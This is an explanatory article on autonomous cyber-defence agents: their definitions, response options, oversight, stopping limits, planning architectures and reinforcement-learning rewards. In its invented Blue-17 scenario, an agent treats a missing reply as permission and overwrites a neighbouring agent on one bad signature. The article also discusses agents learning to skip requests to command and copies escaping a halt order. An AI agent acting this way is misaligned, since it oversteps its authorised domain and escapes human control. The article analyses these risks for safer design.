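# Autonomous cyber agents: software that responds to attacks on its own, and when it should stop

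## What is an autonomous cyber agent?

An autonomous cyber agent is software that senses a computer environment and acts on it over time towards a set goal, without real-time human control. Defenders use such agents to keep a computer or network running and free of intruders. A response is anything the agent does against a suspected attack, from raising an alert to wiping a machine.

Speed is the usual reason for building such software. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), the report of a NATO workshop in Prague, describes agents that patrol a friendly network and react "far faster than human reaction time", before malware (hostile software) can do major damage. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, gives two more reasons: human experts are scarce, and sophisticated malware can degrade or fake the link between a computer and the remote centre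 that monitors it.

The agent works in a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. It reads network traffic and program logs for signs of a possible attack, such as failed logins, abnormal crashes or an account that suddenly gains new privileges. It compares those signs with rules or a statistical model trained beforehand, and selects a response. Its action changes the environment that it reads in the next cycle. In *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott (2019) give an example from their work at the US Army Research Laboratory. A robotic vehicle, itself a physical agent, collects images of roads and buildings for soldiers on foot. A separate software agent on the vehicle's computer detects a software module trying to reach a website associated with malware, and blocks traffic between the vehicle and that site.

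An agent's decisions depend on its detectors, which make mistakes. A false positive is harmless activity that a detector reports as an attack, and a false negative is an attack that it misses. A person who reads a false alert loses a few minutes, but an agent that acts on one interferes with harmless activity. On a battlefield, De Lucia and colleagues point out, this cuts off legitimate and essential communication.

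### The definitions, tried on a firewall

Researchers have never agreed on what separates an autonomous agent from ordinary software. A firewall shows why the line is hard to draw. It examines each piece of traffic trying to enter or leave a network, and allows or blocks it according to programmed rules. Nobody approves the individual decisions, yet few people would call a firewall an agent.

De Lucia and colleagues use a definition from the human-factors researcher L. G. Shattuck, who defines an autonomous software agent as a "self-activating, self-sufficient, and persistent computation". A firewall qualifies because it starts work when traffic arrives, needs no help and never stops. But the definition is too broad. It mentions neither an environment nor a goal, so the clock in the corner of a computer screen would also qualify.

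*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) defines an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. The last condition does the most to separate agents from other programs. A payroll program is not an agent, because its output does not normally alter its next input and it lies idle between runs. A spell checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects words during typing might qualify. A thermostat qualifies, and on a fair reading a firewall does too, because a refused connection changes the traffic that arrives next. Franklin and Graesser conceded that their class was probably too large to be useful as it stood, and expected others to narrow it. They also counted computer viruses as a class of software agent,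 and remarked that users may be unable to recall agents that can move across the internet.

Guarino gives a much narrower definition in *Internal Architecture for Software Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, a position paper for the Prague workshop. Four of Guarino's six traits follow Franklin and Graesser: a tie to a particular environment, sensors and actuators, a goal, and continuity over time. The other two are an internal model of the environment, with some measure of how well things are going, and the capacity to learn, which may extend to changing the agent's own goals. An ordinary firewall has neither, because its list of rules is not a model of the network and does not improve with experience. Guarino knew of no agent outside classified work that met all six criteria. That assessment is now dated, because *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, reports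 real cases in which AI agents carried out significant portions of state-sponsored cyber campaigns on their own. It is less clear whether those agents would meet the learning requirement, but a definition that excludes them until they do would leave out much of what matters about them.

In a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), the legal scholar Tim McFarland describes autonomy from the operator's perspective, as "control applied in a different way, in advance rather than in real time". Suppose a program contains the instruction "if X happens, do A, otherwise do B". Whoever wrote that instruction made the choice in advance, even though the program appears to choose when it runs. McFarland extends the argument to software that learns. Its operator may not know exactly which rules the software is following at a given moment, but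 did intend the learning process that produced them.

Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, adopts this account and draws two consequences from it. First, autonomy doesn't depend on the technique used, so a fixed list of instructions can make a system autonomous, just as machine learning can. Second, a system can have a different degree of autonomy in each of its functions. Haataja's example is Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The plant's computers had no outside connection, so the developers had to put every function into the code beforehand.

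On this view a firewall is autonomous, and Haataja lists many firewalls as examples. McFarland agrees that they fit the description but thinks most firewalls do too static a task to interest a regulator. An intrusion prevention system comes closer to being of interest because it may judge whether activity is malicious, reconfigure the firewall to block it and repair the damage, for instance by removing infected email attachments.

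McFarland suggests that people tend to call a system autonomous when they cannot foresee the exact steps it will take. Tanel Tammet, a computer scientist writing in the same volume, replies that this is true of nearly all non-trivial software, because it contains bugs and nobody can predict the data it will receive. Tammet is right, so unpredictability is a poor way to distinguish autonomous software from other software. But the objection does not refute McFarland's main point, that autonomy is control exercised in advance. If so, one can ask of any agent what its makers and operators permitted it to do, and whether they should have. Those questions matter more than whether the software counts as autonomous.

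### What an agent can do, and who can stop it

The possible responses run from harmless to drastic.

| Response | What the agent does | Cost of a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Records the suspect activity in more detail | Storage space |
| Alert | Sends a warning to a person | An analyst's time |
| Throttle | Slows a connection or an account | Poor service for a legitimate user |
| Isolate | Cuts a machine, program or connection off from the rest | Work stops until someone reconnects it |
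| Revoke credentials | Cancels passwords, keys or open sessions | A person or service loses access everywhere at once |
| Delete | Removes files or programs | Permanent loss if no copy exists |
| Rebuild | Wipes a machine and installs a clean copy | Loss of recent work, and of evidence |
| Act outside the network | Enters or disrupts someone else's computer | Harm to a stranger, and possibly a breach of law |

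The order is approximate, because isolating a hospital's main server can do more harm than deleting a file from a laptop. Isolating a machine and revoking credentials are forms of containment, which means cutting off a machine, account or connection so that an attack cannot spread. Rollback means undoing a response and restoring the earlier state. It is simple for a blocked connection and depends on good backups after a deletion, but it cannot undo the hours a service was down. The defender may be unable to restore anything outside its own network.

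Organisations often write their responses down in advance as a playbook, a sequence of steps that software can run, such as isolating a laptop, cancelling its user's sessions and alerting the analyst on duty. They can also declare an authorised domain, the set of assets, times, data and actions within which the agent may act alone. A stopping limit is a rule for when the agent must halt, hand over to a person or go no further.

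Human oversight of an agent is usually described in three ways. A human in the loop approves each action. A human on the loop watches and can intervene, and an intervention that stops or reverses an action is called an override. When humans are out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the actions. These labels fit individual functions better than whole systems, since the same agent might block a website unsupervised, isolate a laptop while an analyst watches, and wait for approval before it wipes a server. A human on the loop also needs enough time to intervene, and Haataja warns that the speed of these systems makes it hard for people to step in when something goes wrong.

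The last row of the table depends on attribution, which means establishing which person, group or state is behind an attack. Jody Prescott, in Podins, Stinissen and Maybaum's *2013 5th International Conference on Cyber Conflict* (2013), calls identifying an attacker accurately and quickly enough to respond perhaps one of the hardest problems in lawful cyber warfare. Prescott cites a survey of 21 senior US officers with experience of cyber operations, who thought the certainty their rules demanded was "arbitrary and unrealistically high". Their complaint shows that even trained staff rarely reached that level of certainty, and an agent that responds in seconds has less evidence to use.

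### Half a minute in the life of Blue-17

De Lucia and colleagues put most of these elements into one invented scenario. Blue-17 is an agent that a human operator has installed on a soldier's device, such as an Android phone, to defend it. Blue-19 and Blue-23 do the same job on neighbouring devices. A command node, Blue-C2, directs all of them when communications allow. The enemy has one agent, malware called Red-35. The times below only illustrate the order of events, not the speed of any real system.

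Red-35 enters the device 0.1 seconds after the start, and Blue-17 misses it. At 0.2 seconds the malware begins to operate, and Blue-17 detects suspicious activity and predicts a probable compromise. At 0.22 seconds Blue-17 requests instructions from the command node in an encrypted message, split into small pieces and hidden in normal traffic. No answer comes because the enemy is disrupting communications. At 3 seconds Blue-17 sends a request to its two neighbours. They receive it, but no reply has reached Blue-17 by 10 seconds, so it chooses another course and, at 12 seconds, confines Red-35 and its communications in a honeypot, a decoy environment where a defender can watch an intruder without risking anything valuable.

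Then a late reply arrives from Blue-17's neighbour, Blue-23. At 23 seconds Blue-17 checks the message's cryptographic signature, a code that proves who sent it. The signature is invalid, so Blue-17 concludes that Blue-23 may be compromised. Five seconds later it quarantines or destroys Blue-23's code, and at 28.3 seconds it overwrites Blue-23 with a fresh copy of itself.

Blue-17's response to Red-35 is easier to justify than its response to Blue-23. De Lucia and colleagues write that a fully autonomous agent must be highly confident both in its detection and in its course of action. Blue-17 was not confident about Red-35, and the honeypot suits that doubt because it contains the suspect without destroying anything. The response to Blue-23 was far harsher and was based on a single bad signature. That signature could have come from a compromised Blue-23, an outsider posing as Blue-23, or a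 garbled transmission. Malware in full control of Blue-23 might well have had the right key and signed correctly. An enemy who knew how Blue-17 worked could use forged messages to make it wipe healthy agents.

*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* also discusses the risk that an agent able to copy itself will spread beyond the intended network, as the Morris worm did in 1988 and Stuxnet did later. One remedy would require a certain number of devices to consent before an agent moves to a new one. Another would give the agent boundary rules, so that a copy outside its network removes itself. The authors say both need more research. They also want agents to stay within law, ethics and the chain of command while learning. Blue-17 might learn that requests to the command node are generally fruitless, and stop sending them. This case is awkward for McFarland's account,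 because the operator intended the agent to learn but would never have approved of it learning to stop sending requests.

The scenario does not settle when an agent should stop. Blue-17 gave its commanders less than three seconds before it looked elsewhere, too little time for a person to read the request, let alone weigh it. It then took the lack of a reply as permission to act. It could have stopped at the honeypot and waited, but that would have left a possibly compromised neighbour running. Kott describes the general problem as balancing the risk that an agent harms a friendly computer against the losses that could follow if it does nothing.

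It is also not obvious that Blue-17 should have acted on Blue-23's device, since its task was to defend its own. The designers had installed a container, a compartment in which agents can run, on every device in the network. This made it possible for Blue-17 to enter the device, but did not settle whether it was permitted to act there. Both devices belonged to the same army, but on a civilian network, a machine that an agent believes to be compromised may belong to an employee, a customer or a supplier.

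Blue-17 never leaves its own network to pursue Red-35. But malware often communicates with a machine elsewhere, and a defender may want to shut that machine down. Entering or disrupting a computer outside one's own network in response to an attack is called hack-back. The target may be a third-party system, one that belongs to neither the defender nor the attacker. De Lucia and colleagues expect military networks to operate in cities where most devices belong to neutral civilians and the enemy may control some of them. Haataja warns that a conflict could escalate at machine speed if states build agents that hack back automatically.

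## How does a software agent differ from a robot?

A robot senses its surroundings and acts on them through a physical body. *The Design Space of Social Robots* (2018) treats that body as the main difference, since an autonomous agent has "mental agency" while an autonomous robot has physical agency as well. Vignard (2017), in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, quotes Guarino's view that robots and software agents differ mainly in the environment where they operate, because embedded software is central to a robot's behaviour. McFarland also intends his account of autonomy to cover both. Robots and software agents can therefore make decisions in the same way, but many methods of stopping a robot depend on its body.

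Public debate about autonomous weapons has mostly concerned physical machines. As Conn (2016) reports, the US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A program could meet that definition as easily as a missile, although the department's directive on such weapons excludes cyber systems. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) gives a very similar definition for software and lists the modes in which it can operate. One mode is loitering, which drones also do when they circle until a target appears. Another is self-replication, which has no counterpart in physical weapons such as missiles because they cannot build copies of themselves.

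### One body or many copies

A person who wants to stop a robot can usually find it, then block its path, switch it off or wait for its battery to run down. A software agent has no battery of its own, so it has no such time limit unless its designers add one, such as an expiry date. Daniel Trusilo and Thomas Burri noticed this difference when they adapted a scheme for the ethical assessment of robots to software. Their chapter in Liivoja and Väljataga divides a robot's autonomy into autarchy (running on its own energy supply), independence of human control, interaction with the environment, learning and mobility. They found autarchy meaningless for software, which runs wherever the host computer has electricity.

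Software agents also move differently from robots. *Systematic Comparison of Software Agents and Digital Twins* (2023) defines a software agent's mobility as the ability to send its program and current state across a network and resume work at another site. Unlike a robot, software moves by copying itself, and the original remains until something deletes it. Trusilo and Burri compare the spread of software to fire because each new copy is free.

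An order to halt must therefore reach every copy, and the operator has to know where the copies are. Manufacturers can put serial numbers on a robot's parts, but code can hide inside an innocuous program. In the Blue-17 scenario, the agent's last action was to copy itself to a neighbouring device. A commander who then halted only the original would have left the copy running. The two would also have soon become different. According to *The Design Space of Social Robots*, systems with the same hardware and software diverge once they are in different places, because each adjusts to the outcomes of its own choices. As the copies diverge, the operator can learn less about the others by testing one of them.

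Some agents have no single location. Haataja notes that autonomous weapons are normally electromechanical systems, whereas a software agent can run on one computer or be spread across many. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes a research challenge in which five agents defend different segments of a network. Halting one would leave its segment undefended while the other four kept running. Trusilo and Burri point out that it can be hard to say where such a system begins and ends, and someone has to decide that before ordering it to stop. Designers can avoid much of this trouble by keeping an agent on one known server and making it unable to copy itself, in which case it may be easier to find than a drone.

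### Speed, reach and borders

Like software agents, the automated missile defences on some warships react faster than people can. But a ship's gun fires at one target at a time, within a range the crew knows. Vignard observed in 2017 that people already could not observe or control automated responses to network threats in real time. Trusilo and Burri worry that one automated response could set off another in a loop too fast for anyone to interrupt.

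Misty Blowers, Hugh Harney and Gregory Wehner describe how gateways, the machines that pass traffic between networks, could fail collectively in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, the NATO workshop report. In their example, each of many gateways learns to slow down when traffic from one source suddenly rises. This is sensible for a single gateway, but if they all do it in an emergency, the network slows down just when people need it most. No gateway has malfunctioned, so a stopping limit that checks each agent separately might not halt any of them. Blowers and her co-authors suggest varying the devices' logic, as it varies among people, and testing them as a group in realistic conditions.

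They also assess an agent's risk by its impact, or how much harm it can do, and its reach, or how far that harm can extend. A weapon's reach is its range, and they argue that reach must not exceed what the mission needs. An agent on a network may reach every device there and other networks too. Disconnecting the network from the outside world limits that reach less than it seems to, as people learned when Stuxnet spread beyond its target.

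A software agent's effects can also be harder to notice because they may occur far away. Somebody may see a robot cross a border by land, sea or air. Network traffic crosses borders constantly, so an agent that blocks or disrupts an address may affect a machine in another country without its operator realising. Trusilo and Burri add that people may come into contact with such software without knowing it. Someone knocked over by a robot can shout or press an emergency button, but someone whose account an agent has blocked may see only an error message and not know whom to tell.

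*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that networks are much easier for an autonomous agent to handle than the physical world, because traffic follows well-specified formats. Trusilo and Burri agree that a program never has to cope with ice, rubble or gusts of wind. This should spare software agents some of the mistakes that robots make. However, an attacker may design network traffic to deceive an agent, a danger that natural hazards such as ice don't pose to a robot.

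### When the agent runs on the system it defends

A software agent may have to defend the same computer it runs on, whereas a robot rarely has to repair its own controller while using it. Malware on that computer can disable the agent or feed it false information. De Lucia and colleagues therefore propose placing the agent outside the device's operating system, separated from it at the hardware level. The agent must still be on the same physical device, because it could not monitor the device's files from elsewhere on the network.

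This arrangement protects the agent from malware but does not ensure that a person can stop it. An agent that disconnects its own machine may also cut off the connection a person would use to halt it. If it wipes the machine, it may erase the record of why it acted. And if the halt function is in the compromised part of the system, it may not work.

The agent may also learn from the same system it is changing. If it blocks all connections from a branch office after a false positive, for example, it stops receiving the traffic that could show that the office's connections were harmless. Attackers can also interfere with learning by corrupting an agent's training data or its model, as Nandi Leslie and her co-authors warn in another chapter of the workshop report.

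A stopping limit that relies on the agent's own confidence is only as reliable as the data behind that confidence. This is a reason to keep the limit where the agent cannot alter it. Blowers, Harney and Wehner consider separating an agent's rules so strictly that any change to them makes the agent destroy itself, and perhaps the device. On a hospital server, that could do more harm than the changed rules would.

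### Five conditions for deployment

Ryan Thomas and Martin Drašar, also writing in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, list the conditions that limit what an agent can do in a given place: mobility, lethality, criticality, connectivity and computing power. They had military systems in mind, but most of their points apply to civilian ones. These conditions also affect how easily someone can stop the agent.

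Thomas and Drašar use "mobility" to mean the movement of the host, not of the software. They expect an agent in a building to face the fewest limits, because it should have ample power, computing capacity and connections. An agent on a vehicle, a soldier or a missile has less of all these, and its actions may have physical consequences. The agent in the building can do more, but people can also reach it more easily.

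Agents that can kill need closer scrutiny or narrower powers. Thomas and Drašar suggest that a person should have the final say over lethal decisions. Alternatively, engineers could physically separate the weapons from the part of the system that the agent controls, so that even a rogue agent could not use them. This solution comes from machine safety, and it works for software wherever engineers can create a physical gap, such as by keeping a backup disconnected from the agent so that the agent cannot delete it.

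Critical systems, whose failure has severe consequences, already have trained staff and procedures that limit human error. Agents will probably introduce new kinds of error, so Thomas and Drašar want those procedures updated. They expect engineers to prove mathematically what an agent can do, test it more thoroughly, or run several versions that vote on each action. Voting would catch a fault in one version but not a mistake that all the versions share, which was the problem with the gateways.

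Opinions differ most on connectivity. Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, argues that an agent must run on the military vehicle it defends, because soldiers nearby probably lack the skills or time to take over when the link to a remote centre fails. He accepts that human control will often be impossible. Thomas and Drašar are more doubtful. Where links are unreliable but an agent needs them to make quick or accurate decisions, they leave open whether the agent is worth the extra training and certification. Both views start from the same difficulty. Losing the connection makes a local agent useful but also prevents anyone from recalling it, so its stopping limits must be on board before the connection fails.

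Advanced agents need computing power, which requires space, electricity and cooling that small platforms lack. Hardware has improved since the workshop, but a small drone's battery still limits what it can run, so its designers must choose which functions to include. They may be tempted to cut back on the functions that check and record the agent's decisions, since the drone flies just as well without them.

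### Drones and power grids

The contrast between robots and software weakens when the software controls a machine. Haataja describes a NATO research scenario in which an agent aboard an unmanned aircraft must defeat malware while communications are down. The agent is software, but the aircraft serves as its body. *Self-Healing by design* (2026) notes that attacks on navigation systems can lead to course deviations and crashes, and that attacks on steering or propulsion can leave a vessel unusable. The agent could cause similar harm if a false positive led it to isolate the navigation computer in mid-flight.

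Halting the agent might not help either. In the workshop report, Benjamin Blakely and Paul Theron ask what an agent should do when it cannot reach an acceptable decision. It could do nothing, act on weaker evidence, return home or destroy itself. They conclude that no single action suits every case, so the agent must be given the right one for its mission before it starts. For example, stopping is usually safe for a warehouse robot, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight.

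Power grids raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. In the literature reviewed for *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints* (2026), a common first response to a compromised asset is to isolate it, after which another agent can take over its tasks. But *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for software that learns to operate grids, treats it as a violation if a section of the grid is cut off from the rest or if demand is not met, and either violation ends the simulation. Isolating a computer from a data network can cut off part of the grid if the computer controls a vital line. In that case, isolating the computer may be dangerous, although it is often the cautious choice in an office.

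Sometimes the defence is itself a physical action. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (2025) proposes responding to an attack with load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid stable. The method interrupted attacks with an overall F1 score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. That score combines missed attacks and false alarms, so readers cannot tell from it how often customers would lose power unnecessarily. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) warns that physical faults can also spread back into the computers. An agent might then mistake a failing sensor for an intruder.

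Grid operators have long experience of such risks. *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes a series of fallbacks: first a conservative rearrangement of generation, then automated protection and, in extreme cases, controlled load shedding. It argues that faster control needs stricter rules, with monitoring and fallback built into the design. An agent on a grid can use some of these existing safeguards, which an agent on an office network would usually lack.

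In Undark's *Forget Killer Robots*, Kott was unsure whether US restrictions on autonomous weapons covered cyber-defence software, but thought they probably should if an agent's error could have threatening consequences. The harm an error could cause is a better test than whether the agent has a body, because software that can cut power to a district needs limits at least as strict as those on a factory robot.

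### What self-driving cars can teach

Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because regulators have already had to decide where a machine may operate alone and who is responsible for it. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts those rules to cyber defence and keeps several of their ideas, the simplest of which is bounded operation. A self-driving car may be allowed to drive only on certain roads or in certain weather, and an agent can similarly have an authorised domain.

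Handover is harder to apply to software agents. A car can signal its driver to take the wheel, but Kang and colleagues find that the driver has no single counterpart in cyber defence. The organisation that deploys the agent authorises it, a supervisor in the security operations centre oversees it, and outside suppliers are responsible for parts of the system. Somebody has to decide in advance which of them will receive the agent's request for help.

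Handover also requires the system to recognise when it cannot handle a situation. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), written by a roboticist, criticises vendors for marketing automated scanners as autonomous when they only follow programmed rules and cannot adapt to unforeseen situations. Customers may then reduce human oversight when they need it most. The paper uses "autonomous" more narrowly than Haataja does, but its warning holds under either definition.

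In principle, event records also work well for software agents. Investigators can use a car's data to reconstruct a crash, and an agent can log what it detected, what it did and which version of its software was running. But investigators would need more from the agent's log, because there may be no wreckage or skid marks to compare it with.

Kang and colleagues find three limits to the analogy: harm spreads across many customers and providers, the software has a long supply chain, and an adversary may attack the safeguards. A car does most of its damage in one place, and stopping it usually ends the danger, but a mistaken action on a shared cloud service can affect many customers. There may be no single operator who can see all the damage, let alone stop it.

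An agent's supply chain may include models, playbooks and plug-ins from different companies, which have suppliers of their own. An update from any of them could change how the agent behaves in a domain that its operator tested with an older version. Cars also have suppliers and receive software updates, so this is a difference of degree. Still, Kang and colleagues have good reason to want records that identify each component, because without them nobody may know which one to withdraw.

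The adversary is the most serious of the three limits. Cars can be deceived too, and Blowers, Harney and Wehner imagine one tricked into treating pavements as roads. But most drivers never meet anyone trying to make their brakes fail, whereas a cyber-defence agent exists because people attack the systems it defends. Attackers can target both its logs and its stop control. An attacker who can trigger the stop control can switch off the defence, and one who can block it can keep a deceived agent running. Kang and colleagues would therefore give the operator at least two independent ways to halt an agent, and keep its records where the agent cannot rewrite them.

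Some parts of robot safety have no direct equivalent in software. Trusilo and Burri dropped physical safeguards, a system's appearance and its effects on the natural environment from their assessment. Stopping a software agent also achieves less than stopping a robot. A robot arm that stops no longer pushes against whatever is in its way, but when a software agent halts, the accounts it has blocked stay blocked and the files it has deleted are still missing, so someone also has to roll back its changes.

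## How does an agent choose a response?

Suppose a detector reports that a company laptop is sending files to an unfamiliar server at two in the morning. The cause could be a thief, or a backup program installed the previous afternoon. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four designs of defensive agent, which would handle this alert differently. Scripted agents run fixed sequences of actions. Planning agents work out a sequence from a model of the network, and reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error. Language-model agents rely on what a large language model learned from its training text.

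### Fixed playbooks

A scripted agent compares the alert with the trigger of each playbook, such as "large upload to an unknown address outside office hours". If one matches, the agent checks the playbook's conditions, for instance that the device is a laptop and not a server. If they are met, it runs the playbook's steps in order. If no trigger matches, it does nothing or passes the alert to a person.

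If an agent follows fixed rules, anyone can read beforehand what it will do. Adding a limit takes one more line, such as "never isolate a server". But the agent treats a backup program like a thief if both meet its conditions, and a thief who copies files slowly during office hours may not trigger any rule. Detection often has the same weakness. Markus Kont and Alex Poylisher note in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* that most tools in practice look for signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. Signatures are fast to check but depend on prior knowledge and are prone to false positives.

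Adding AI to a playbook product does not necessarily change this. According to Frydman and colleagues, these products still choose from a maintained set of responses and do not devise new ones. An expert has to devise a response to each unfamiliar attack, which is one reason containing a breach typically takes weeks.

### Planning over a model of the network

A planning agent keeps a description of the system it defends and uses that description to predict what each action would change. The NATO research group behind the Prague workshop published a detailed blueprint for such an agent, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019). The blueprint was meant to give different countries a common starting point so that their agents could work together.

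Their example is a parked military vehicle undergoing maintenance. Malware hidden in the maintenance equipment enters the computer that steers the vehicle and starts probing for the battle management system, which handles orders and status reports. An AICA agent on the steering computer would respond through five core components:

1. **Sensing** collects data about the vehicle's computers and about the agent itself, and puts them into a standard format.
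2. **World state identification** compares the data with stored patterns. A steering computer that scans the network matches a pattern of trouble, so this component activates the planner.
3. **Planning** searches the agent's repertoire for actions that could improve the situation, and produces one or more plans. A plan can be conditional, with later steps depending on the results of earlier ones.
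4. **Action selection** ranks the plans by criteria such as cost, speed and risk. It removes steps that conflict with the agent's goals or the technical constraints, and adds precautions.
5. **Action execution** carries out the plan and monitors the results. If a step fails or has an unexpected effect, it adjusts the plan.

Other components support these five. The agent stores a model of the system and its likely threats, a record of past states, a record of how the system changes, and its own goals. A learning component updates this knowledge after each action. A collaboration component can consult other agents, a command centre or a person when the agent cannot reach a satisfactory conclusion.

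In the vehicle, the first agent raises an alert, which starts diagnostic tests. The malware then changes a file in the battle management system, and the agent there detects that the change happened outside scheduled maintenance. A third agent, on the radio system, blocks further configuration changes made without special privileges. The agents isolate their own systems and begin recovery only after these steps. They respond more carefully than Blue-17 did to its neighbour, because each step is harsher than the last and follows new evidence. The vehicle is also parked, so isolating its systems does little harm. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks will come during a mission.

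The blueprint allows an agent to take destructive actions, such as deleting software, only on the computer where it resides and only under rules of engagement. Blue-17 would have broken that rule when it overwrote Blue-23. The blueprint also requires designers to provide a way for a remote controller to observe, direct and modify the agent when communications allow.

The blueprint also does not specify how agents negotiate with each other or how they revise a plan that is already running. It cannot guarantee that the agent's model is right, either. If the model of the accounts department omits that the laptop also runs the payroll, the agent will underestimate the disruption caused by isolating the laptop.

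#### How long to deliberate

Careful planning takes time and computing power, which an agent under attack may not have. Blakely and Theron therefore propose, in the workshop report, that an agent try quick methods first and move to slower ones only when it has to. It begins with patterns learned before deployment, which settle the unambiguous cases. If those fail, and there is enough time and power, it applies machine learning to its current situation and past experience. Next it asks a human operator. If that produces no decision, it uses game theory, building a short tree of possible moves and their consequences to find a move that probably serves the mission. As a last resort, it takes a fail-safe action loaded before deployment.

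A separate review step accepts or rejects the proposal from each stage, and after a rejection the agent moves on to the next stage. The review step is therefore very important, but Blakely and Theron leave its acceptance criteria to further research.

The order of the stages is also debatable. If the agent can't reach a human in time, it makes what Blakely and Theron call "a reasonable guess" about the outcomes of its actions. It therefore makes some of its hardest decisions alone, after two automatic methods have already failed. A more cautious design would go straight to the fail-safe when no human responds, though this could give the intruder more time.

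#### The prototype and the 2022 exercise

*Case Study A* (Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues, 2023) describes a first AICA prototype, which an international working group built in 2021. The prototype could respond to a reported attack with a defensive action in a narrow range of scenarios. The group assembled it from open-source programs in containers, which are self-contained software packages. The containers made it easy to scale up, but running several at once could burden a small device such as a drone. The prototype showed that the framework could run, but it lacked automated reasoning and a way of representing knowledge, both of which a planner needs, so it did not show how well such an agent would plan.

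A larger test followed at NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise in Estonia in 2022. Blakely, Billings and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, gave a prototype agent to three of the six teams, chosen at random. Each team had to run the computers of an imaginary military base and a simulated micro-grid (a small local power network) while attacking the other teams and defending against theirs. No team knew the scenario beforehand. A power cut of more than ten minutes could have taken critical systems offline. The researchers measured how long the systems stayed up and asked the teams for their assessments.

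All six teams kept their grids online, according to Argonne National Laboratory, the US laboratory that developed the prototype, so the three teams with the agent did no better on that measure than the three without it. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference, and with so few teams, even a clear difference would have been weak evidence. Argonne also describes the prototype as software that advises its users on what to do next, and the researchers listed automated responses among the things to improve. The exercise therefore seems to have tested the software's advice more than its ability to respond to attacks on its own.

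#### Mayhem, and the option of doing nothing

Software had already made its own defensive choices in 2016, in the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge. In this contest, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, programs competed to find and repair software flaws without human help. A team could lose points for installing a repair if it interrupted a program or slowed it down. The winning system, ForAllSecure's Mayhem, therefore weighed the penalty for each repair against the risk of leaving the flaw, and could choose not to patch it.

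Kott and colleagues distinguish the work of Mayhem and its rivals, which repaired friendly software, from that of AICA, which is meant to defeat malware already inside a system. But both kinds of agent need some way to recognise when a response would do more harm than it prevents. For Mayhem, the contest's scoring rules determined how much each harm counted. A company has no such rules, so somebody has to decide how serious it is to lose the accounts laptop for an hour.

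### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, designers express such judgements as numbers and the agent works out how to behave by trial and error. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, set out the basic terms:

- The **state** is the condition of the network at a given moment, including which machines an attacker controls. The agent sees only part of it, for example one bit per machine showing whether a detector has raised an alarm.
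- An **action** is one of the choices open to the agent, such as scanning the network, restoring a machine or doing nothing.
- The **reward** is a number that the agent receives after each action. It may be negative.
- The **policy** is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability of each action in each state.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, G:

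G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

An agent that learns from its mistakes cannot safely train on a working network, so researchers use simulators. One of the best known is CybORG, developed for the CAGE challenges (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation), a series of public contests. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) presents these contests as a way to compare different kinds of algorithm under the same rules. The second challenge, CAGE 2, simulates 13 machines in three sub-networks. At each step the agent receives 52 bits of information, four per machine, and chooses among 145 actions. The attacker starts on an ordinary user's machine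 and tries to reach a server that the organisation's operations depend on.

#### What the rewards imply

The rewards in such simulators usually combine penalties for compromised machines with penalties for disruptive actions. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, give part of the reward table of Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator than CybORG:

| Action or event | Reward |
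|---|---|
| Do nothing | +0.5 |
| Scan the network | 0 |
| Reduce a machine's vulnerability | −0.5 |
| Restore a machine | −1 |
| Add a decoy machine | −8 |
| Isolate a machine | −10 |
| More than 30% of machines compromised | −1 for each compromised machine |

Bates and colleagues call these values arbitrary and find no clear justification for their size. The penalty for isolating one machine is the same as for restoring ten, so training on this table strongly favors restoring machines over isolating them. A real company might well prefer isolation because it leaves the files and the evidence in place.

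A short episode shows how a penalty affects the agent's choice. Hicks and colleagues give a simpler set of typical rewards: −2 when a machine is compromised, −1 for restoring a machine and +0.1 for not intervening. Suppose the simulator contains only the accounts laptop, the −2 applies at every step while the laptop is compromised, and a restore works at once. An intruder gets in at step 2.

| Step | Agent restores at step 3 | Agent never restores |
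|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 2 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| 3 | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| 4 | +0.1 | −1.9 |
| 5 | +0.1 | −1.9 |
| **Total** | **−2.6** | **−7.5** |

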